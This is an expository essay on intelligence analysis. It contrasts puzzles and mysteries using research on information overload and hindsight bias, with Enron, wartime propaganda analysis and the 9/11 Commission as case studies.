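The two experiments used different kinds of question. Slovic's races had already been run, but the handicappers saw only what a bettor could have known beforehand, and to that bettor the winner was a mystery. The questions about Kidd were puzzles, because they had known answers, many of which Kidd himself could probably have supplied. In both experiments, confidence rose more than accuracy as participants received more information. An analyst working on a puzzle can therefore also have too much information, if most of it has little to do with the answer.

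### Later experiments, and the ones that disagree

Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie ran the closest thing to a replication, using American college football. Experts on the sport began with six performance measures for each unnamed team and received six more at a time, up to 30. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) reports that the experts picked the winner 63 percent of the time at first and 67 percent at the end, while their confidence rose almost three times as much, from 68 to 79 percent. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, suggest that people do not allow for their limited ability to use additional information.

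Information can also make predictions worse. In the basketball experiments described in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), everyone saw statistics on the games, and some also learned the teams' names. Those who knew the names relied less on the statistics and predicted less accurately, though the names made basketball fans more confident. In a version with real bets, the fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

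Merely thinking about details may have a similar effect. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments with 10,895 participants. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting which team would win. This is much more evidence than eight handicappers provide, although Kelly varied what people thought about rather than how much they knew.

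*Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* (Peterson and Pitz, 1986) found the opposite. In its experiments, people gave a range that should contain the true number 90 percent of the time. Their ranges were too narrow, as is usual in such experiments, but when they had more information, they predicted better and gave wider ranges, so they became less overconfident. One possible reason is that people who must give a highest and a lowest plausible figure have to think about how their prediction could be wrong, while a handicapper who writes "30 percent" does not. If so, analysts' overconfidence depends on how a government asks for an estimate as well as on how much material they have read.

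People who gather more information also tend to make more accurate estimates and predictions, provided the information has some predictive value, according to three studies in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*. But participants chose how much to gather, so those who gathered more may already have been more careful thinkers. If so, giving the same information to everyone else would help less.

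None of these experimenters studied intelligence analysts at work. The handicappers received accurate figures from a standard chart, and nobody was trying to deceive them. They also started with the five items they had chosen themselves, so they had already judged everything that came later to be less useful. An analyst working on a closed country may lack even those first five. The Oregon handicappers also couldn't ask a stable hand whether the favourite was lame, whereas an intelligence service can send someone to find out what it most needs to know.

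Heuer accepted that more information sometimes improves a judgment, but he argued that this depends on how it affects the analyst's mental model, the set of beliefs about which factors matter and how they affect one another. Most new information either adds detail about factors already in the model or introduces factors that turn out to matter little. It raises the analyst's confidence, because so much material seems to support the conclusion, but it barely affects accuracy. A judgment improves when the analyst learns that an important factor has a different value than he thought, or that the model is wrong.

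Heuer's example of a question that better data can answer is whether a military division is ready for combat. Analysts largely agree on what to check, so their accuracy depends mostly on how complete and correct the reports are. They have no such agreement about how to judge a country's political future, and two analysts can read the same cables and reach opposite conclusions. Heuer concluded that the CIA had more to gain from improving its analysts' models than from collecting more information. The experiments support this only indirectly, since nobody compared the benefits of spending money on analysts with those of spending it on collection.

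### What Enron's investors could have known

Gladwell made a similar argument about Enron. The company reported earnings of nearly $1 billion for 2000, when its shares reached $90 and its market value was $70 billion, according to The New York Review of Books. Skilling resigned as chief executive in August 2001, and Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. In 2006 a jury convicted him of fraud and a judge sentenced him to 24 years in prison. The prosecutor had told the jury that the case was simple, a matter of "truth and lies", and that shareholders were entitled to know the company's financial condition. Gladwell replied that "Enron wasn't really a puzzle. It was a mystery" (reprinted in the blog The Weird World of Economics, 2007). In his view, investors already had the facts they needed but had failed to make sense of them.

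His best evidence is Jonathan Weil, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Dallas. In late July 2000, an acquaintance in the investment business suggested that Weil find out where Enron's earnings came from. Weil read the company's public filings and learned that it used mark-to-market accounting. Under this method, when Enron signed a contract to supply energy for many years, it estimated the profit it would eventually make and reported much of it immediately. Because nobody knows what electricity will cost in ten years, the estimate depended on Enron's own assumptions.

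Gladwell says Enron's accountants flew to Dallas to meet Weil and were candid about this. Weil found that $747 million of the earnings for the second quarter of 2000 were "unrealized", meaning the company had not yet received the money. Without them it would have reported a loss. The *Journal* printed his article in its Texas edition that September. James Chanos, an investor who specialised in betting against overpriced companies, read it, studied the filings himself and began betting against Enron in November.

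Six business students at Cornell University had become suspicious even earlier. For a class project in spring 1998, they read Enron's footnotes and ran statistical tests that accountants use to detect doctored figures. They concluded that Enron "may be manipulating its earnings" and was taking far more risk than its competitors, according to Bayesian Heresy (2007), another blog that quotes Gladwell. They posted their 23-page report on the university's website with the word "Sell" on the first page.

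The students were right about Enron's accounts, but their warning about the share price came too early. The shares were at $48 when they wrote and nearly doubled over the next two years, so an investor who bet against Enron on their advice would have lost almost as much as he staked. Business students also write many reports like this one, and Gladwell had no reason to mention those that warned about healthy companies. Still, their work and Weil's show that an outsider could find serious trouble in the public record. The Yale law professor Jonathan Macey, in a passage Econlib quotes from Gladwell's article, goes further and says that "the truth wasn't hidden".

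Nocera's example of the broadband business counts against Macey's claim. *Enron and the curse of contrarianism* (Monck, 2007) quotes Nocera as conceding that Gladwell's central point was "largely correct", because Wall Street should have paid more attention to what Enron disclosed. But testimony at the trial showed that insiders had kept other facts out of the filings too. Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer, ran partnerships that were supposed to take over some of Enron's risks. He told the jury about a secret list of promises that these partnerships would not lose money on their deals with Enron. Investors could learn from the filings that the partnerships existed, but not that these promises had been made.

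Enron was therefore mostly a collection of puzzles. One was how much of the reported profit had arrived in cash, which Weil worked out from public documents. Another was what had been promised to Fastow's partnerships, but as with the broadband business, only insiders knew the answer. The main mysteries were what would happen to the profits and when other investors would lose faith in the company. The distinction affects what a regulator should do, although Monck calls it "tedious" and semantic. Better-trained analysts might have noticed the missing cash, but only a whistleblower or an investigator could have exposed the promises.

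Gladwell argued against those who wanted Enron to disclose more. The company had about 3,000 special-purpose entities, separate companies it set up to borrow money or hold assets, often to keep the debts out of its own accounts. Talking Biz News quotes his estimate that the paperwork for each one probably ran to more than a thousand pages, or at least three million pages in all. He was surely right that publishing them would not have helped shareholders much, but a single page listing the promises to Fastow's partnerships would have helped a great deal. Investors had both too much information and too little, and they could not tell from the number of pages which was the bigger problem.

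Not every reader had a strong reason to look for trouble, either. Writing on the Darden blog, a business-school author who had studied Enron for years agreed with Gladwell that much of the evidence against Skilling was already public. But Sherman's *Enron*, a review of the press coverage, quotes *Business Week* admitting after the collapse that it had "celebrated" Skilling's vision when it should have been examining the company's partnerships. Chanos could make a fortune if Enron fell, while most magazines, banks and ratings agencies had nothing comparable to gain from spending a month on its footnotes.

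### Reading Goebbels's broadcasts

Gladwell's other example is the Allied analysts of the Second World War who listened to German speeches that anyone with a shortwave radio could hear. *A bit of real Journalism* (Philmon, 2007) quotes his description of them with admiration. In 1943 German leaders began to boast of a secret weapon, and some officials in London suspected a hoax.

The analysts thought Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, was unlikely to promise Germans a weapon that did not exist, because he needed their trust and had prepared them for bad news when the submarine war went badly that spring. By November the analysts considered it "beyond reasonable doubt" that Germany had such a weapon and that it was of a new type. In August the broadcasts had stopped mentioning it for about ten days and then become less definite, so the analysts inferred that something had delayed it.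 British bombers had in fact attacked the research station at Peenemünde that month. Because the boasts later became more specific, the analysts estimated that the weapon would be ready between mid-January and mid-April 1944, give or take a month.

The weapon was the V-1 flying bomb. Gladwell writes that virtually all the predictions came true, but the first V-1s hit England on 13 June 1944, about four weeks after even the widened range had ended. The analysts were right about the weapon but somewhat wrong about the date because, in November 1943, whether Germany had such a weapon was a puzzle, while when it would use the weapon was still a mystery. This was partly because the Allies had yet to bomb the launching sites in France, which they began doing on a large scale in December.

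The analysts did best on the puzzle, although Gladwell presents the episode as a triumph of the skills that mysteries require. They solved it without a stolen document by relying on the rule that Goebbels avoided promising his own people what he could not deliver. That rule did not hold for the rest of the war. In the war's last months, German propaganda still promised weapons that would bring victory, and an analyst who relied on the rule would have expected those weapons to arrive.

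One success cannot show how often the method worked. Gladwell took the story from the political scientist Alexander George. George's *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) is a better guide because it compares wartime inferences from Nazi propaganda with captured German records. Such a comparison can include failed inferences, which few people have reason to retell.

### When more information does help

Heuer compared good analysis to medical diagnosis. A doctor thinks of the illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms, then orders the test that will best tell them apart. Heuer preferred this approach to the popular image of intelligence as a mosaic, in which analysts gather as many pieces as possible until a picture appears. In practice, he said, many pieces fit several pictures, and analysts tend to form the picture first and then choose pieces to fit it. He had some support from studies of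 medical students, in which those who said they relied on collecting information thoroughly, instead of forming and testing hypotheses, were well below average at diagnosis.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says exactly how much a piece of information should count:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

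Suppose an investor in 2000 thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Enron's profits exist mainly on paper. Another quarter of record earnings should not change his estimate, because Enron would report them whether or not the profits were real. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many such reports he reads.

Now suppose he learns how much tax Enron paid. Gladwell mentions that it paid no income tax in four of its last five years, since the tax authorities did not count profits that it had yet to receive. As an invented example, suppose 80 percent of companies with paper profits would have such a record, but only 10 percent of companies with real profits, which can also avoid tax through large deductions. The ratio is then 8, the odds become 8 to 9, and the probability rises from 10 to 47 percent. This one fact changes the probability more than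 all the earnings reports do because it is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

The tax record was also useful because it did not depend on Enron's own estimates of future prices. Information that repeats what an analyst already has adds little, even when it is accurate. Statisticians can show this with a simple model. Suppose that every item about a racehorse measures its speed with the same amount of error, and that the errors in any two items have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of n items is then as accurate as the average of this many unrelated ones:

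n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, five items are worth about 1.7 unrelated ones and 40 items are worth about 1.95. No matter how many more the handicapper reads, he will never get the equivalent of more than two. This may partly explain why Slovic's handicappers did no better with 40 items than with five, since all the items came from the same kind of chart and many described the same few races. A handicapper who counts them as 40 separate pieces of evidence will feel surer than he should. An intelligence service makes the same mistake if it treats five reports from one colonel as five confirmations.

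More information can help most when a supposed mystery turns out to contain a secret. In 2000 Enron agreed with the video-rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films to homes over the internet. Investors valuing the broadband business could have argued for months about whether people would pay for such a service, and no document could have settled the question. But an investor who learned what Enron's executives already knew about the business could have stopped forecasting demand for films and sold the shares.

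A fact that would settle the question does not always exist, and an intelligence service that assumes one does may spend years looking for it. Before paying for a spy, a government can ask, as Nye did about Yeltsin, who would know the answer. If somebody would, a single well-placed source may be worth more than everything already in the files. If nobody would, a source can still report on the factors that will shape the outcome, and those reports are useful to the extent that they would change the estimated odds.

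## Why does a mystery look like a puzzle once the outcome is known?

A mystery turns into a puzzle once the event has happened. The question of who would win the Russian election became a puzzle when the polls closed. Treverton noted the same change in two of his examples in Smithsonian magazine. The hijackers' trail was easy to pick up after the September 11 attacks, and prosecutors successfully treated Enron as a puzzle after it collapsed.

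Once the outcome is known, investigators usually ask whether officials should have foreseen it. The answer depends on what officials could have learned and how likely the event was at the time. The outcome is weak evidence that they should have foreseen it, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias.

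### The war with the Gurkhas

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff devised a standard test for this bias as a doctoral student in Jerusalem. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, he describes giving Israeli students a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and British officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses".

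One group of 20 students read only this passage. Four other groups of 20 also read a sentence saying how the war ended. Each got a different ending, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome from the information in the passage.

| Outcome | Estimate without any ending | Estimate after reading that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
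| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment with 367 students, about half of whom judged two stories. The stories covered the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and the cases of two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

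Heuer described the research to his CIA colleagues in a chapter of his book, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999). Like Fischhoff, he says that learning an outcome roughly doubles its perceived likelihood. The odds did roughly double, but the probability rose by less. Each student divided 100 percent among four outcomes, so the average outcome started at 25 percent and rose to about 36 percent.

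The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of the sentence about officers learning caution on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.3 among those who read no ending, 5.8 among those who read that the British had won, and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The sentence fits a British victory better, since officers who learn from defeats may go on to win.

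It is sometimes right to raise an estimate after the event. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the next ball will be blue is then 50 percent. If it is blue, the estimated chance of drawing another blue ball should rise because the person has learned something about the mixture. It should rise to 57 percent if every mixture seemed equally likely at the start. Similarly, a reader might learn from a British victory that the British army was stronger than the passage suggested. The error is to believe that one would have known this beforehand.

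Fischhoff tested for that error in a second experiment. He gave 80 students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing them. Their estimates for the reported outcomes still averaged 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know the endings. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the ending had answered. Students who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An inquiry has a similar task when it judges what officials should have thought.

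The Gurkha war, however, is a poor example of people failing to ignore an outcome. In the second experiment, students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 29.8 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for those who read no ending. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. Most of the effect came from his other three stories.

### Remembering one's own forecasts

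People can also misremember their old forecasts. Just before President Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Later they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their figures. After two weeks, 67 percent of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84 percent did.

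The evidence was weaker for events that students believed had not happened. Only 57 percent erred in the expected direction, which could easily be chance. Many students also missed the second session, and some of them did not answer the questionnaires that the researchers mailed them.

By the students' own account, about 10 percent of the outcomes they had given no chance had occurred, yet they remembered giving low probabilities to very few of the events that happened. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine a forecaster who gave an event 30 percent but remembers giving it 50. He may resolve to prepare better for events he rates at 50 percent, and the next event he rates at 30 percent will catch him unprepared again. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, a 2025 reflection on the 1975 paper, warns that a seemingly "surprise-free past" may lead to a "surprise-full future".

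Heuer tried a small version of this experiment on CIA analysts, but few had ever put numbers on their forecasts. The results were not clear-cut, though he thought they tended to support the earlier ones. He expected professionals to be even more biased than students because their careers depend on their judgment. That is plausible, but he had not shown it. As a CIA officer, he had an interest in finding that the agency's critics were too harsh. But he applied the research to his colleagues too, concluding that their judgments were not as good as they thought.

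### Later evidence

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't know it. The effect was larger for almanac questions than for real events and case histories. Almanac questions are puzzles, so hindsight bias affects puzzles too. It makes people think they already knew a fact or would easily have found it.

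Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), ran it with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60, according to FORRT's replication page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but that report and the one by Seda and colleagues describe their results in nearly the same words and may share a sample.

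In a 2026 paper quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Hartmut Blank and other researchers write that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". Psychologists also measure several things under this name, and they do not always rise and fall together. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome by about 7 points, but their ratings of how foreseeable it had been fell by nearly 13.

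Hindsight bias seems to depend partly on having a causal explanation. When David Wasserman and colleagues repeated the Gurkha experiment in 1991, participants showed the bias if they read that the winning side's discipline had decided the war, but not if they read that a freak downpour in the dry season had changed the fighting. Written histories can also show the bias. Meuer and Oeberst (2022) mention a comparison of Wikipedia articles from before and after various events. Most showed no bias, but those on disasters did. Inquiries may therefore be especially prone to hindsight bias, since most of them explain what caused a disaster.

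### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter described the same difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in December 1941. She called evidence that points to the coming event a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading material around it noise. She says, in a passage Fischhoff quotes, that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", because everyone can see which disaster it pointed to. Before the event, the same report could mean several things.

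In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to some of his papers, Fischhoff recalls that her book strongly influenced his dissertation. He credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame Admiral Husband Kimmel, the naval commander, for missing signals among the noise. By early December the attack was a puzzle, because Japan's commanders knew what they planned. Hindsight made it look easier than it had been for the people who had to solve it.

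An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the reports that fit it. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 threat reports in a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of resembling the next attack by coincidence. After the attack, an investigator can expect to find about ten that fit. The chance of finding none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. A handful of matching reports is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the attack.

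Not every match is a coincidence. Treverton writes in Smithsonian magazine that nobody followed up on warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix before September 11. To judge that failure fairly, an investigator needs to know how many other warnings looked equally serious at the time.

### A warning that appears nine times in ten

Even a real signal may leave an attack unlikely. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a country has a 2 percent chance of an attack in any given year. A certain warning pattern, perhaps a burst of threatening messages, appears in 90 percent of the years with an attack and 30 percent of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, the averages would be:

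| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern appears | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Pattern does not appear | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Officials would see the pattern in 312 years, and an attack would follow in 18 of them, or about 6 percent. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The pattern is three times as likely in a year with an attack as in a year without one, so seeing it raises the odds of an attack from 1:49 to 3:49.

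An inquiry, however, begins only after an attack. In 18 of 20 cases, it will find the pattern and can truthfully report that the warning signs were present. That 90 percent is the probability of the signs given an attack, but a reader may mistake it for the probability of an attack given the signs, which is what officials needed. In the other two cases, the inquiry may still find a failure by concluding that the agency should have collected more information.

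The most important figure is how often the pattern appears in quiet years, and the files on the attack do not contain it. If that figure were 1 percent instead of 30, there would be only about 10 false alarms for every 18 attacks that followed the pattern. Seeing the pattern would then raise the chance of an attack to about 65 percent, and officials who ignored it would deserve much more blame. But an investigator reading only about the attack would find the same signs whether the figure was 1 percent or 30.

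Even a 6 percent chance of an attack can justify a precaution. If the precaution is certain to prevent the attack, it is worth taking on average whenever it costs less than 6 percent of the damage. Reinforcing some doors might meet that condition, but closing every airport for a year would not. An inquiry can therefore criticise officials for neglecting a cheap precaution without claiming that they should have known the attack was coming.

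### What inquiries are for

Governments usually set up an inquiry to explain what went wrong, decide who was responsible and recommend changes. If the inquiry finds a report that nobody passed on, it can explain the failure and hold whoever had the report responsible, and the government can announce a new rule about sharing reports. If the inquiry concludes instead that officials faced a 6 percent risk and were unlucky, there may be nobody to punish and nothing obvious to reform.

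Successful prevention rarely leads to an inquiry. If the police respond to the warning pattern by adding guards and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the guards prevented one. Officials therefore learn mostly from the years when prevention failed.

A commentary printed with Fischhoff's reprinted paper describes a similar problem in medicine. Some hospitals try to improve safety by reconstructing accidents to find and eliminate the errors that caused them. The commentator thinks this approach is particularly vulnerable to hindsight because it requires an accurate reconstruction of the past. He would rather study the conditions in which doctors and nurses work, such as the information they have when they make decisions. But he admits that hindsight can distort this kind of study too, by making the important information look more noticeable than it was.

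Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, attributes a manslaughter verdict in Italy to hindsight bias. A group of scientists and a former government official had assessed the danger of an earthquake six days before one devastated the city of L'Aquila and killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison because they had not warned the public. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014. Hindsight may not fully explain the case, though, because prosecutors complained that the group had falsely reassured residents. A court can judge that complaint by what seismologists knew at the time, even though nobody could have predicted the date of the earthquake.

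Experiments show that people who know an outcome often overestimate how likely it was beforehand, but none has shown that these incentives make inquiries mistake mysteries for puzzles. Applying the finding to an official inquiry means extrapolating from students who spent half an hour on a questionnaire to commissioners who may spend a year on the evidence. Thousands of documents might help commissioners recover the uncertainty that officials felt, but might also make it easier to write a convincing story in which everything led to the disaster. The officials under investigation have the opposite incentive, since they benefit if the commission decides that nobody could have known.

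### Can investigators correct for hindsight?

Telling people about the bias does not seem to help much. Heuer reports that researchers briefed one group on the earlier experiments and asked them to compensate for the bias, but the group could not. Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Training people to avoid biases in general does somewhat better. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials of such training and found a small average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, but most of the trials were not about hindsight.

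*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a different result. Participants who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59 percent at first. When the researchers then asked them to judge it as if they did not yet know the outcome, they lowered this to 49 percent, a drop about as large as the usual hindsight bias. They may have recovered their earlier uncertainty, or they may have realised that the second number ought to be lower.

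Heuer recommends asking whether the opposite outcome would also have looked predictable from the same information. An investigator who can explain a quiet year as easily as an attack should doubt that the evidence pointed clearly to either. Hal Arkes and colleagues tested a related method on neuropsychologists in 1988 and found less hindsight bias among those who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis. But in 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found that asking people for ten ways events could have gone differently made the bias worse. Participants struggled to think of that many, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. Investigators may do better to work out one or two alternatives in detail.

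Analysts can also write down probabilities before the event, so nobody has to rely on memory. This would have prevented the errors that Fischhoff and Beyth found, but it might not change how predictable an outcome feels. Rubin reports that Blank and his colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how much they had expected their results. Those who had registered their plans in advance gave much the same answers as the others. A written forecast also records only what analysts thought, so an inquiry still has to decide whether they should have thought something else.

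An inquiry could come closer to Fischhoff's original design by removing the outcome from the files and giving them to analysts who do not know the case. This is hardly possible after a famous disaster, but it could work for a minor coup or a failed plot abroad. Investigators could also choose several quiet years at random and search those files just as thoroughly for the warning signs they found before the attack. If the same signs are common in those years, their presence before the attack is poor evidence that officials should have expected it.

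## Have official inquiries treated mysteries as puzzles?

The experiments on hindsight bias cannot show whether a particular commission suffered from it, so one has to read what the commissioners wrote. The charge against them is that they treated questions nobody could have answered beforehand as though the answers had already been available. A reader can check each criticism a commission makes of officials by asking whether the fact they missed existed at the time.

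Two cases make a good test because the agencies erred in opposite directions. In 2001 American intelligence failed to stop the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 American and British intelligence warned of Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

### What the 9/11 Commission found

*Foresight—and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report that contains its main verdicts, begins with Wohlstetter's remark that signals look clear after the event. The commissioners wrote that before judging others they had asked whether today's insights "would really have been meaningful at the time". They then found failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

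Their most detailed criticism concerns two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA watched a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. In *Spying Blind*, a study of the CIA and the FBI, the political scientist Zegart (2007) reports that the CIA photographed Mihdhar and learned his full name, his passport number and that he held a multiple-entry US visa. But it did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist, which would have barred him from the country.

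The two men flew on to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them, and landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. In March a report from Bangkok gave Hazmi's full name and his flight, but nobody at the CIA saw that it mattered. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have identified him from its own database, but it waited to be asked. The CIA put Mihdhar on the watchlist on 23 August 2001, nineteen days before the attacks.

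Two other warnings came from FBI field offices. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote a memo saying that bin Laden might be training terrorists in American flight schools. Zegart says the memo never reached the top of the bureau or any other intelligence agency. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Agents in Minneapolis were convinced he was planning an attack with a large aircraft, but headquarters refused to seek a warrant for his computer files. The 9/11 Commission found that the director of central intelligence had received a briefing on the case headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The acting director of the FBI learned of the case only on the day of the attacks.

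The commissioners listed ten missed "operational opportunities", and the first seven concern Mihdhar, Hazmi or the meeting in Malaysia. Most of these seven were puzzles, because one agency had a fact that another needed. The commissioners also saw them as puzzles, and wrote of how hard it is to assemble "the puzzle pieces gathered by different agencies".

The commissioners did not claim that putting the pieces together would have saved the World Trade Center. They doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, because neither man was a pilot and al-Qaeda had coped when other recruits could not get into the country. Letting the men in and following them might have led the FBI to others, if it had been patient and had not lost track of them. The commissioners called these "difficult what-ifs".

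### Posner's objection and Zegart's count

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in the *New York Times* that a story like this leads readers to judge in hindsight. Because they know the ending, they notice every missed chance and are tempted to blame a broken system, when the hijackers may have been skilful or lucky. Posner expanded the argument in a book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), where he calls the Commission's analysis superficial and says it exaggerated the benefits of centralising control over intelligence. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, describes the book as frankly pessimistic in arguing that there are strong limits on what anyone can do to prevent serious surprise attacks, and that the United States has probably reached them.

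Posner is right that the list of ten opportunities starts from men now known to be hijackers. Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told the commissioners that the Malaysian operation was one of many and "not heavy water yet". The list omits suspects whom the CIA lost in other cities and who never harmed anyone. Without them, nobody can tell how much Mihdhar stood out in January 2000.

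But officials could have put Mihdhar on a watchlist without thinking that he stood out. The list existed to keep dangerous people out of the country, and the CIA believed that he belonged to al-Qaeda and knew that he had a visa. A clerk who applied the rule to every such person would have listed him without forecasting anything, so his visa was not a mystery. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later admitted that the CIA should have listed him at once. Zegart attributes the lapse to habit. For forty years the agency had had little reason to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States, and it had no formal training for the task. One employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the CIA's bin Laden unit to put such people on the list.

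His whereabouts were not well hidden either. According to a blog post by Zegart, the FBI searched public records on the night of the attacks and found his San Diego address within hours. He had left the city the year before, so the address would not have led agents straight to him, but it would have given them somewhere to start.

Zegart counts 23 missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, eleven by the CIA and twelve by the FBI. Many of them overlap, which makes the total less damning than it sounds. If each had a 5 percent chance of stopping the attacks (an invented figure) and all 23 were independent, the chance that at least one would have worked would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69 percent. But if most were repeated failures to pass on the same few facts, there may have been only about five separate chances, and the figure would fall to 23 percent. Zegart writes that no one will ever know whether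 the attacks could have been prevented.

Her better answer to the charge of hindsight relies on studies written before the attacks, so knowledge of the attacks could not have biased them. *9/11* (Zegart 2007), another post on the same blog, describes two years spent tracing what had become of 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies, drawn from a dozen unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. Of the 340, 84 percent concerned four problems: sharing information, working as a team, setting priorities and recruiting human sources. The government had fully carried out 35 of the recommendations before the attacks, and many of those only called for more study. It had done nothing about 268.

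The recommendations are good evidence that the agencies were known to be weak. They are weaker evidence that those weaknesses caused the disaster, because almost any intelligence failure could be blamed on poor teamwork or badly set priorities. The Commission also describes a few weeks when the same unreformed agencies worked well together. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing in explosives, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport. People were already nervous about computer failures at the millennium. The FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing, passed information on freely, and warnings reached local police and airport managers. So the agencies could share information under the old structure when they were alarmed enough. By the summer of 2001 that alarm had faded outside a small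 circle of officials.

### Dots and imagination

People often say that in these lapses the agencies failed to connect the dots. In the children's game, the dots are numbered and make only one picture. Schneier, in *Intelligence Analysis and the Connect-the-Dots Metaphor*, suggests imagining a million pictures with unnumbered dots, laid on top of one another. He thinks the best comparison is searching for a needle in a haystack, because more data only adds irrelevant material to search through.

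Finding a needle in a haystack is still a puzzle, however, because the needle is already there. Schneier argues that such puzzles are much harder than they appear in hindsight. That is a reasonable defence of the officials who received the Phoenix memo, which was one theory among a great many. It is a weaker defence of those who handled Mihdhar's case, because the CIA had already identified him by name.

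Schmitt, in *Truth to Power?*, complains that the Commission hardly tried to explain why nobody connected the dots. He estimates that no more than half a dozen of the report's nearly five hundred pages deal directly with analysis, and the only large point he finds in them is that analysts lacked imagination. Thomas Kean, the Commission's chairman, likewise said in the Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Report Assails Failures* that the attacks revealed a failure of policy, management and capability but "above all, a failure of imagination".

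Here the commissioners were dealing partly with a mystery. In the late 1990s, whether and how al-Qaeda would strike inside the United States depended on plans it had yet to make and defences it had yet to test. The commissioners mostly blamed analysts for not thinking the question through, rather than for not predicting the answer, so the charge that they treated a mystery as a puzzle mostly fails.

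In 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate predicted attacks in the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the likely targets. The Commission considered the estimate an excellent summary of what was known at the time. But a six-page update in 1997 mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda, although the agencies had since learned that he ran his own terrorist group. The agencies produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the September 11 attacks.

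Officials had considered that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered a "suicide hijacking operation" and judged it unlikely, because hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners if they died. Military planners dropped the idea of an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because they found it unrealistic. The commissioners complained that nobody had acted on such ideas by searching for evidence or changing defences.

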